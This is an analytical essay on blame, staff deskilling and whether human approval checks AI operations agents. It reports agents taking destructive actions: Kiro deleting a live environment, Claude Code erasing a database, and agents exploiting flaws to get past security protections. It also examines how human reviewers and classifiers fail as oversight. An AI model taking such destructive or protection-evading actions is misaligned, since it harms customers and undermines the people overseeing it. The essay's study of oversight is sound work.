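A well-known dispute over blame for an AI agent's actions involves Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS system used by customers had been disrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment in which the system ran. It had the same permissions as the staff using it, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

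Amazon replied that the cause was user error, in the form of misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company argued that a badly configured role (the set of permissions attached to an account) could cause the same problem with any tool or with a manual change. Afterwards, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

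The newspaper also described a second outage involving a different Amazon AI tool. Amazon said the newspaper's claim that this outage affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December disruption are largely compatible, since an agent can choose a destructive action and a badly configured role can allow it. They differ over whose control mattered most.

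By the Financial Times's account, the engineers gave up much of their control when they handed the problem to Kiro. They could have predicted that it would change something, but perhaps not that it would delete the whole environment. A second reviewer might have prevented this, so the people who decided which changes needed review had more control over the outcome than the engineers did. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If so, this wasn't the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes, because someone could have known enough to prevent it.

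By Amazon's account, whoever configured the role had control. This does not suggest a responsibility gap either, since people set permissions and can check them. But "user error" could describe different situations. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, but did not specify who had granted them. The engineer deserves some blame if they carelessly gave themselves too much access, but if another team had set up the role, they would be taking the blame for a setting they may never have seen. Amazon also states that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, so either someone had changed that default or someone approved the deletion, and neither account establishes which.

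Amazon's comparison with other tools is only partly convincing. Anyone with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. But an ordinary script deletes only what it was written to delete, whereas this agent decided that deletion was the right remedy. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) points out that the engineers had authorised a task, but nobody had authorised that judgement. Broad permissions are therefore riskier for an agent than for a script, and whoever grants them has to consider everything the agent might choose to do.

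In *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, Landymore suspects a moral crumple zone, though he doesn't use the term. Employees had told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Landymore argues that if the AI goes wrong under such a policy, the company will blame the employee and never the managers who promoted the tool. That is possible, but Amazon hasn't publicly named or punished anyone over the December disruption. Its main remedy was mandatory peer review, which changed how the organisation works and suggests that Amazon didn't see the problem as one engineer's carelessness.

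Blame is simpler when one person makes all the decisions. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, erased a live website and a database holding years of course material while Alexey Grigorev was using it to update the site. A setup mistake on his new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had relied too heavily on the agent and removed checks that should have prevented the loss. He had chosen the tool, set its permissions and removed the checks himself, so it was fair for him to take most of the blame. At AWS, different people may have made those three decisions.

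In March 2026, Amazon had another dispute with the Financial Times, over outages on its shopping site. Amazon acknowledged that AI was involved in one of them, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also said its systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have. The engineer could have checked the advice, but other people were responsible for the wiki and for the safeguards that failed to contain the error. The company that has to answer for an outage often also writes the first explanation of it. According to Nolan, an internal Amazon document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for.

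### Tracing a change to the right agent

Some engineers hope to settle such questions with better measurement. In *Closing the Responsibility Gap in AI-based Network Management*, Figetakis and Refaey (2025) propose an audit system for networks where AI agents from several companies make changes. They argue that when an agent causes problems, that agent should be culpable rather than the whole network.

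They tested the system in a simulation with three management agents and eight network elements, which are software functions in the core of a mobile network. One agent controlled four elements and the other two controlled two each. At every step, the simulation picked an agent at random and increased or reduced the resources of its elements. The auditor, a learning program, received data on the effects of the changes but not on which agent had made them. It gained a point for naming the right agent and lost one for naming the wrong one. The best algorithm they tried attributed 96 of 100 test changes correctly, and two others attributed 93 and 89 correctly. Random guessing would be right about 33 times.

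The result is promising for an operator that can't see its vendors' logs, but the test was easy compared with a real outage. Only one agent acted at a time, and Figetakis and Refaey used the same arrangement of agents and elements throughout. In a real network, two agents might make changes that are harmless separately but cause a fault together, and then there is no single right answer. In a network that makes a million decisions a day, even a 4% error rate would mean 40,000 wrong attributions daily.

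The audit system also calculates each agent's share of responsibility for the users' experience. It takes these shares from the weights of a second model, which learned to classify the network's condition as poor, normal or good. The shares were 33.9%, 34.3% and 31.8%. They reflect how strongly the model relies on each agent's elements in general, so they provide little evidence of who caused a particular fault and none of who acted wrongly.

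Even a perfect attribution would only identify the cause. Everyone agrees that Kiro deleted the environment, yet Amazon and its critics disagree about who was at fault. To settle that, an investigator has to find out what information the agent had, who set its permissions, whether anyone could have foreseen the action and who should have checked it. Calling the agent culpable doesn't answer any of these questions. Attribution is still useful because it shows investigators whose decisions to examine, and it can clear an engineer whose system didn't contribute to the failure.

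### Strict accountability

Strict accountability covers even harms that the organisation couldn't have controlled. Matthias would object that it is unjust to hold people responsible for machines they couldn't control. But this objection is weaker for a company that chose the machine and profits from it than for the engineer on shift. The company can also pay for a harm without accepting moral blame.

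The main argument for strict accountability is that it rewards caution by the people who decide whether and how to deploy a system. If an operator pays only when someone proves it was at fault, a controller that nobody understands can be an advantage, because it makes fault harder to prove. Suppose a controller saves the operator €2 million a year but has a 10% chance each year of causing an outage that costs users €30 million. Tighter limits on the controller would cost €0.5 million a year and reduce that chance to 2%. Suppose also that users who must prove fault succeed one time in five. The operator's expected yearly costs would be:

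| | Users must prove fault | Operator always pays |
|---|---|---|
| Without the limits | €0.6 million | €3 million |
| With the limits, including their cost | €0.62 million | €1.1 million |

If users must prove fault, the operator does slightly better without the limits, even though the limits would reduce expected harm to users by €2.4 million a year. If the operator must pay for harm regardless of fault, the controller loses money without the limits but is worth having with them. The operator can respond to this incentive with only a rough idea of the risk and some way to reduce it, even if it doesn't control or understand each decision.

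These invented figures also leave out some difficulties. A missed emergency call has no obvious price. An operator that pays for every harm its automation causes, but not for harms it could have prevented by automating, may keep slow manual procedures that are worse for users. The operator bears the cost, while the manager who approved the controller may have collected a bonus for the savings and changed jobs. Strict accountability can change her decision only if the operator makes her answer for the outcome, for example by having her sign off on the known risks and explain any failure to the board.

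The argument doesn't apply to staff who can't change the design, such as the engineer on shift, who can't rewrite the controller, narrow its permissions or order more tests. Threatening to punish her for every outage might make her watch the screen more closely, but it might also make her switch off useful automation at the first alarm or hide small mistakes that others could learn from. At Three Mile Island, the control-room staff had no gauge for the cooling water, and penalties wouldn't have given them one. It is fair to hold the engineer accountable for what she can do, such as following procedures when she has time and reporting when the controller behaves strangely. If she reports it and her managers leave the controller running, they should be accountable for what it does next.

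## How operating staff lose their understanding of the system

An engineer has to know how a controller normally behaves to report that it is behaving strangely. She learned much of this by doing the controller's job herself. After the controller has done that job for two years, she may no longer know what the network is doing at a given moment, how it would respond if she changed something, or how to find a fault quickly. She can lose any one of these kinds of knowledge without losing the others, and they fade at different speeds.

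### Awareness, a working model and practised skill

Awareness of the present state means knowing both what the system is doing now and what its automation is doing. Endsley, who studies how people work with automation, separates the two because someone can be right about one and wrong about the other. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they knew they were descending but not which instruction the autopilot was following.

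Staff can lose this awareness within minutes if the controller acts while they are busy with something else, and rebuilding it takes time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes how people who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The engineer in the football example had ten minutes before delay passed its limit. If she had needed 15 minutes to catch up with the controller's earlier changes, she would have run out of time before starting on the fault.

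An engineer with a working mental model of the network can predict the effects of a change, such as which links will fill up if she closes another. Making changes by hand tests that model each time, because she sees whether the result matches what she expected. Staff who only watch get much less of this feedback. Their model can go out of date slowly as the network grows, or overnight when a vendor updates the controller.

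Practised skill is the ability to find the cause of a fault and correct it as quickly as the situation requires. Bainbridge points out that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and compares unused knowledge to a school subject someone passed an exam in and never thought about again.

| Loss | How it arises | How fast | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the present state | The controller acts while staff do other work | Minutes | When someone has to take over |
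| Working model | The system changes, and staff no longer test their predictions | Overnight after an update, otherwise months | When the system does something unexpected |
| Practised skill | Staff stop diagnosing and repairing faults | Weeks to years | When the automation can't handle a fault |

The speeds at which staff lose each kind of understanding are rough judgements. An engineer who returns from a two-week holiday has lost only her awareness of the system's current state, and may regain it by reading the logs for an hour. An experienced engineer who has just joined from another operator has the skill but no mental model of this network. Someone who has watched dashboards for a year may know about every alarm tonight but be unable to trace any of them to its cause.

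### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical plants. She observed that designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave staff the rest. That includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making staff write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Staff also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it works faster and uses more factors than they do. If the company installed the computer because human judgement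 wasn't good enough for the task, staff have no obvious basis for overruling it.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a link between two cities loses a little capacity every week because of a failing component. The controller moves traffic to other routes, so delay stays at 40 milliseconds and no alarm goes off. After two months the other routes are full, and delay jumps across the region. An engineer who had been moving the traffic by hand would have wondered in the second week why she had to keep doing it.

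Taking over is harder still, because something is usually wrong by then. The operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice than someone who runs the system every day. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automation, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training them.

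Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and part of it applies poorly to networks. Fine control of a valve by hand depends on physical timing, which matters little to an engineer typing commands. Her points about diagnosis apply much more directly. She also recognised that staff who deal with frequent alarms are an exception, because they get plenty of experience in their normal work.

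### A thousand incidents and ten engineers

Suppose each engineer at an operator handles 100 incidents a year, or about two a week. The operator then brings in an AI agent that resolves 90% of incidents. Each engineer now handles ten a year, less than one a month, and those ten are the hardest because the agent passes on only what it couldn't resolve.

The number of hard incidents hasn't changed. If 900 of the original incidents were routine and 100 were hard, each engineer still handles about ten hard ones a year. But she no longer handles the 90 routine ones, which taught her what normal readings look like and what usually happens after a restart, so she comes to the hard ones without that preparation.

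The effect is greater for any particular type of fault. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 incidents involve a failed switch to a backup database, so each engineer used to see two a year. If the agent resolves 18 of them, the ten engineers handle the other two, so each sees one every five years on average, by which time many will have changed jobs.

Counting incidents exaggerates the loss in one respect. If a routine incident takes 20 minutes and a hard one takes three hours, each engineer's time on incidents falls by half, from 60 hours a year to 30, while the number of incidents falls by 90%, from 100 to ten. The remaining hours are probably also more instructive than time spent repeatedly restarting the same server.

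An operator could give each person more practice by putting fewer people on call. Four engineers would handle 25 of the remaining incidents each, but each would be on call two and a half times as often. The number of incidents could also grow. *AI in SRE*, by Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that organisations are aiming for up to a fourfold increase in productivity from AI coding tools, and argues that manual operations can't keep up. If incidents also quadrupled, the agent would leave 400, or 40 for each of the original ten engineers. But a better agent that resolved 99% of the original 1,000 incidents would leave each of the ten only one a year.

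The operator's usual statistics might not reveal a problem. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that the average incident will get shorter while complex ones take much longer. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 incidents are routine and the agent cuts these from 20 minutes to five, while the other 100 go from three hours to four because the engineers handling them are less practised. The average falls from 36 minutes to 28.5, so a manager who looked only at the average would see an improvement of about a fifth.

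Customers might still be better off overall, since the total time lost to incidents has fallen by the same fifth. Whether the trade is worth making depends on which service is down for the extra hour. Losing the ability to call an ambulance matters far more than losing a reporting tool.

### Laboratory experiments on losing awareness

Psychologists have tested parts of Bainbridge's argument for decades. In an experiment published in 1995, participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies written rules. When the system failed, participants who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

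A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation, −1 if it worsens with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task by hand. Awareness also tended to be worse with more automation, with a correlation of −0.29.

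The experiments behind these averages disagree considerably. Only nine measured manual performance after a failure. Five found that more automation made it worse, three found essentially no effect, and one found an improvement. The damage seemed greatest where automation went from analysing a situation to choosing the action, with a correlation of −0.90, but that figure comes from only two experiments. It would suggest particular caution between Levels 2 and 4 of the telecom autonomy levels, where the system takes over the decision. An earlier experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), instead found that people recovered worse when automation had carried out the task.

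Most of the 18 experiments used students, and a laboratory session is too short to show how skill fades over years. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from their parts, so researchers should build their knowledge from observations in complex workplaces. The experiments give good reason to expect staff to lose awareness when a controller makes the decisions, but an operator can't use them to estimate how many minutes this will add to an outage.

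### Doctors who work with AI and then without it

Some of the best recent evidence on how AI affects skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. Because hospitals record how often each doctor finds growths, researchers can check whether doctors do worse when the AI is absent.

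*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four centres. The study compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. This was a drop of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop.

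A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted the procedures that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more:

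| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Between the first phase and the last, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

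Pedersen and colleagues suggest why the two studies differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The decline may therefore disappear over time once doctors stop using AI. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian trial can't exclude a decline almost as large as the Polish one. Given its statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to roughly 23% or risen to roughly 31%.

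AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it, but the study compared only six doctors.

### How far the medical results apply to operators

An engineer who has to take over from an agent during an outage is more like the Polish doctors, because she works with AI every day and suddenly has to manage without it. Even if such a decline in skill is temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest it may be, she is unlikely to recover from it during a two-hour outage.

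In another respect, the engineer may be worse off than either group of doctors. The doctors still did every colonoscopy themselves and used the AI only to help search the image, while an agent that resolves 90% of incidents does the whole task in those cases, including gathering evidence and carrying out the repair. But spotting a growth on a screen is mainly a matter of perception, while diagnosing a network fault takes reasoning about causes, and the two skills may fade at different rates. An engineer can also look things up or call a colleague. The medical studies show that a measurable loss of skill within months is possible, but an operator shouldn't use the 6-point figure as an estimate for its engineers.

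Direct evidence would come from following an operator's staff for a year or more after it introduced an agent. In their 2026 review, Bilal and colleagues identified no study devoted mainly to such long-term evaluation of people working with a language-model agent in live operations. In some large cloud studies, the engineers responsible for an incident rated whether the AI's diagnosis seemed correct or readable. These ratings don't show whether the engineers could still have found the cause themselves.

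### Should an agent be the first to respond?

Reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, disagree about how much of this work to give up. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), Boris Tane argues that companies should put AI agents on call in place of engineers. An agent would investigate every alert, fix what it could and wake a person only for new problems, with the evidence already prepared. Tane is building a company based on this idea.

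He mainly argues that an agent can pay attention to problems that people now ignore. Companies set their alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore weak signs of problems that later cause outages. An agent can investigate thousands of small anomalies, such as a queue slightly longer than is normal for that day of the week. This could catch the failing link in the earlier example long before the other routes were full. It would also let engineers sleep, and they probably diagnose problems better when rested.

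Tane suggests a trial that any team could run. An agent investigates the noisiest alert, the one everyone dismisses without reading, and posts its conclusion before an engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often the engineers found something the agent had missed. This is a sensible way to test routine work, but an alert that rarely signals a real problem doesn't represent the incidents an agent would have to hand over. Two weeks is also too short to show how the engineers' understanding of the system changes.

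Lorin Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects agents to resolve many incidents. But he worries that when an agent meets a problem it can't handle, it may not call anyone, and may make the problem worse through several failed fixes before people get involved.

Suppose a database slows down for a reason the agent has never encountered. The agent restarts it, which clears its cache and makes it slower. The agent then adds ten servers, which send the database more requests. After 25 minutes it alerts an engineer, who has to separate the original fault from the effects of two attempted repairs. She doesn't know what happened in those 25 minutes or how this agent behaves when it is failing. She may also have to stop it from making a third change while she is still reading about the first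 two.

People also make incidents worse, as the staff at Three Mile Island did when they shut off the pumps, but Hochstein argues that engineers know how to reason about their colleagues, while agents pursue goals in ways that no colleague would. He cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get past security protections. He also expects more capable models to be harder to predict. However, he is predicting this kind of outage and describes no case in which it has already happened. An operator could reduce the risk by limiting how many times an agent may try before it has to call someone. Rakuten Mobile's energy-saving loop already stops after repeated failures.

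### What an engineer at Anthropic found

Alex Palcuie helps keep Claude, Anthropic's AI model, running, and uses Claude to do it. In a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he said he now turns to Claude before he checks his dashboards, but that it couldn't replace the engineers on call.

Palcuie finds Claude far better than people at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, when one of the company's models began returning errors, Claude traced them to requests that each contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, part of a group of roughly 4,000 created in the same period. Claude concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie said he would have reported a software bug and never called the team that handles abuse.

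Claude was much less reliable at working out causes. Its servers store intermediate results so that they don't have to process a whole conversation again for every new word. When they lose these results, the extra work roughly doubles requests just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded from this pattern that demand had risen and the company needed more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. He could add the correction to its written instructions, but he expected it to confuse correlation with causation in other situations. He also thought a new colleague would immediately believe the wrong diagnosis. Palcuie recognised the pattern because he had been through the same outage many times.

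He had not resolved what he called the learning problem. If Claude finds the error and suggests undoing a change, the engineer may approve the fix and see it work without learning anything. Junior engineers lose the easy incidents they would have trained on. Senior engineers lose a reason to improve the system, because people woken by a fault make it a priority to prevent the next one. If an agent quietly repairs the same fault every night, people may never fix its cause.

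Another team at Anthropic has gone further. *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the systems for building and testing the company's software fail. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it identifies the cause within four. The engineer on call still reviews most of its fixes. This supports Tane's position, though the evidence comes from a company that sells the product, and it doesn't contradict Palcuie. The team can tolerate more mistakes because a failed test holds up the company's own engineers, whereas an outage of Claude affects its customers. Models have also improved since March, so agents can probably now diagnose more incidents correctly. That would make Tane's proposal more attractive and leave engineers with even less practice.

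### Whether explanations and playbooks preserve understanding

An agent could address the learning problem by writing everything down, including an explanation of each diagnosis and a playbook, a set of instructions for handling a type of fault. The agent used by Anthropic's testing team adds the cause, repair and lesson from every incident to a running file, which it reads before each new investigation. When a pattern keeps appearing, the team moves it into a permanent playbook. One of these playbooks has 617 lines and covers a single class of bug.

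A good incident report quickly restores an engineer's awareness, and Palcuie calls summaries for the next shift probably the least complicated benefit of using AI. Bilal and colleagues propose judging a handover by whether the next person can tell what the current hypothesis is, what is still uncertain, what has already been done, who is responsible for what, and what the next safe step is. An agent that records all of this may well write a better handover than a tired engineer finishing a night shift.

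Records can also keep a working model up to date, but only if they are correct and people read them. Palcuie found that Claude's reports on past incidents were readable and convincing but tended to settle on one cause when there had been several. Claude lacked information about, for example, why a team had never tested its backup database. He said unchecked reports had spread within the company and caused a "loss of truth". His team now has Claude mark uncertain points, which people must resolve before the report becomes official. But staff may not notice when a playbook goes out of date if its main reader is an agent.

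Written records are least useful for maintaining practised skill. The engineer who made the 617-line playbook worked through an incident with Claude step by step, then had Claude write down the method. He could guide Claude because he already knew how to investigate that kind of bug. Someone who joins the team later can follow the playbook without ever deciding what to look at next, and may be unable to write one for a new class of bug.

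Suppose Palcuie's lesson became a playbook entry telling staff to check for lost stored results before adding servers whenever requests and errors rise together. One night the same pattern appears, but the cause is a faulty app update that sends every request twice. An engineer who follows the entry finds the stored results intact, and the playbook lists no further steps. A practised engineer would ask what else could double the requests. She might check whether the extra requests came from new users, find that they didn't, and look for a recent change to the app. She has no record of this fault either, but she can choose a test that rules out half the possible causes, even while customers are complaining.

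Bainbridge anticipated this problem. Written procedures can't cover every possible fault, so the company expects its staff to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. Kalache similarly compares learning from an agent's explanations to watching Serena Williams play tennis, which may teach a spectator something but not how to play. He has a commercial interest in promoting practice, because his employer, Rootly, is a partner in a product that simulates incidents for training. But the colonoscopy studies at least make his concern plausible.

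An engineer could learn more from the agent's explanation if she had to write down her own diagnosis before reading it and then compare the two. When an incident is too urgent for that, she could do it the next day, using the measurements as they stood before the agent reached its conclusion. Bilal and colleagues suggest related exercises, such as replaying past incidents and having staff reconstruct the reasons for a change, but they say only that these may help and have no evidence yet that they do. If an engineer can find the cause of a fault only with the agent's report open, the operator has a good record of that fault but little reason to expect her to diagnose a new one.

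## When human approval is a real check

An engineer who needs the agent's report to diagnose a fault will also struggle to judge the agent's proposed repair. Requiring her approval protects the service only if she would reject a bad proposal and rejecting it would leave customers better off.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose phones across a region are slow to connect. An AI agent proposes restarting the subscriber database, which checks each phone's identity before letting it onto the network. According to the agent, a standby copy will take over during the restart. The engineer on duty has to approve or refuse.

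The operator needs enough time within the review window to check the agent's claim about the standby, and evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a direct query to the standby. If the agent has misread the standby's condition and she sees only the agent's summary, she will probably make the same mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a person in the loop helps only if she can independently see what is happening in it. It also warns that people agree more readily with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own.

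The operator must be competent enough to notice what the proposal leaves out. A proposal for a restart, for example, may leave out the risk that a million phones could try to reconnect at once and overload the database again. She also needs real authority to refuse. If her manager questions every refusal and never an approval, she will learn to approve.

Finally, she needs a safe alternative, because refusing the restart leaves the phones slow. She might limit how many phones can connect each second while she investigates. Some agent platforms let people do more than approve or refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask a person to confirm an action or return control to them so they can change the action's settings or add information first.

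### The case for approval

A wrong restart could cut off a region for hours, while a ten-minute check prolongs slow connections by only ten minutes. With such unequal risks, even an imperfect check can be worthwhile. If one in 100 of the agent's proposals is harmful and the reviewer misses one in ten of those, only one proposal in 1,000 does harm. This assumes the reviewer is no more likely to err when the agent is wrong than when it is right.

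CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of physical infrastructure without a human in the loop. They argue that staff supply context the system lacks, catch its errors, and stay in practice for emergencies. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before staff notice them, which is a reason to ask for approval beforehand instead of relying on someone to watch and step in. Where AI updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to trigger human intervention.

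All of these benefits except practice depend on reviewers noticing bad proposals, and recent experiments give reason to doubt that they will.

### Why reviewers approve bad proposals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of planted spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of planted figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of planted errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted.

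A harmful network change is usually more like the last kind of error. The command is correctly written and names real equipment, but it is wrong for the circumstances.

Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. But for an operator, missing a harmful action usually does more harm than refusing a sound one. Requiring staff to justify refusals in writing, but not approvals, could therefore make the service less safe. People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, and a small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. The participants were online workers, and trained engineers may do better.

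Repetition makes the problem worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later measured this in a study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

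An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused six of the 116 it missed, about 5%, so they were even weaker as a second check behind the classifier than their overall refusal rate suggests.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with that classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own systems. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

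People may also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed changes step by step, and participants tended to supervise less closely as their confidence in the agent grew. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

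### Two harmful proposals a day

Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals a day and 1% of them, or two, are harmful. If a reviewer catches 90% of the harmful proposals and rejects 5% of the sound ones, she lets through 0.2 harmful actions a day, or about six a month. The table shows the results if she catches fewer harmful proposals but still rejects 5% of the sound ones. Its last row uses the detection rate of Anthropic's testers.

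| Harmful proposals caught | Harmful actions let through per day | Total rejections per day | Share of rejections that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 11.7 | 15% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 10.5 | 6% |
| 13.6% | 1.7 | 10.2 | 3% |

When the reviewer's detection rate falls from 90% to 30%, seven times as many harmful actions get through, but she rejects only about one fewer proposal a day. A manager who counts rejections would see almost no change. The operator could measure detection by planting harmful proposals that can't take effect, as Anthropic did. Of 20 planted proposals, an attentive reviewer would catch about 18 and a tired one perhaps six.

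Even at her best, about 85% of her rejections are mistakes, because sound proposals are much more common than flawed ones. Each mistaken rejection delays a useful repair, and her colleagues may press her to reject fewer proposals. Reading 200 proposals at five minutes each would also take her almost 17 hours, which is more than two shifts.

The operator could use an automatic filter to choose which proposals she sees. Suppose it sends her 20 of the 200 daily proposals, including on average 1.6 of the two harmful ones, and lets the other 180 proceed. If the lighter load lets her catch 90% of the harmful proposals she sees, an average of 0.56 harmful actions get through each day. That is worse than if a fully alert person reviewed all 200, but much better than if a tired one did. About three in five of her rejections would now be correct.

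*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this trade-off with 125 actions by a coding agent. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. This fell to 42% when the system escalated only 64% of the actions. Both figures are high because the filter was weak on these deliberately difficult cases. The benefit of escalating less follows from the assumed fatigue, so operators can't use the simulation to determine how many reviews their own staff can handle.

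Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harmful. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in each of three roles. It called 87 safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious role. An operator has to settle such differences before it can measure how well its reviewers perform.

### A gate that takes staff workload into account

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, propose a way to choose which repairs need a person. Their system treats automated repair as a decision about whether to act at all. Its aim is:

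maximise expected repair success, subject to expected false remediation ≤ 0.10

False remediation means carrying out a repair that fails or makes things worse. The operator chooses the limit, here 0.10. Besides the available repairs, the system can escalate to a person, wait for more evidence or do nothing. It decides in four steps:

1. It scores each repair on three risks. These are its blast radius (how much of the service a wrong action could affect), how hard it would be to reverse, and how uncertain the result is. The measure of uncertainty is how much five prediction models disagree.
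2. It rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on any one of these risks, however well it scores on the others.
3. It ranks the remaining repairs by expected value, using the eight most similar past incidents and a value learned from earlier decisions.
4. It carries out the best one only if its value is higher than the estimated benefit of escalating. That estimate rises when the diagnosis is uncertain or the service is critical, and falls when the staff on call are busy.

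In one test, a network fault affected a payment service. A restart was the best match for the fault, but it scored 0.59 for being hard to reverse, above the limit of 0.55. The system rejected it and drained the service's connections instead, which scored 0.12. The incident ended after 52 seconds without anyone being called.

The system learns from past records because testing repairs on a live service could cause outages. During training, the penalty for false remediation increases whenever its rate exceeds the limit. The gate is trained separately on which past repairs succeeded and which failed.

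Dai and colleagues tested this on Train Ticket, a benchmark application made up of 41 small services. They caused 11 types of fault, and 1,664 incidents gave them 8,320 decisions for training and testing. The main results were:

| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediation | Decisions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook for each fault type | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
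| Learned policy without a safety limit | 77.8% | 13.8% | 49.5% |
| Learned policy with a single risk limit | 77.6% | 13.2% | 28.4% |
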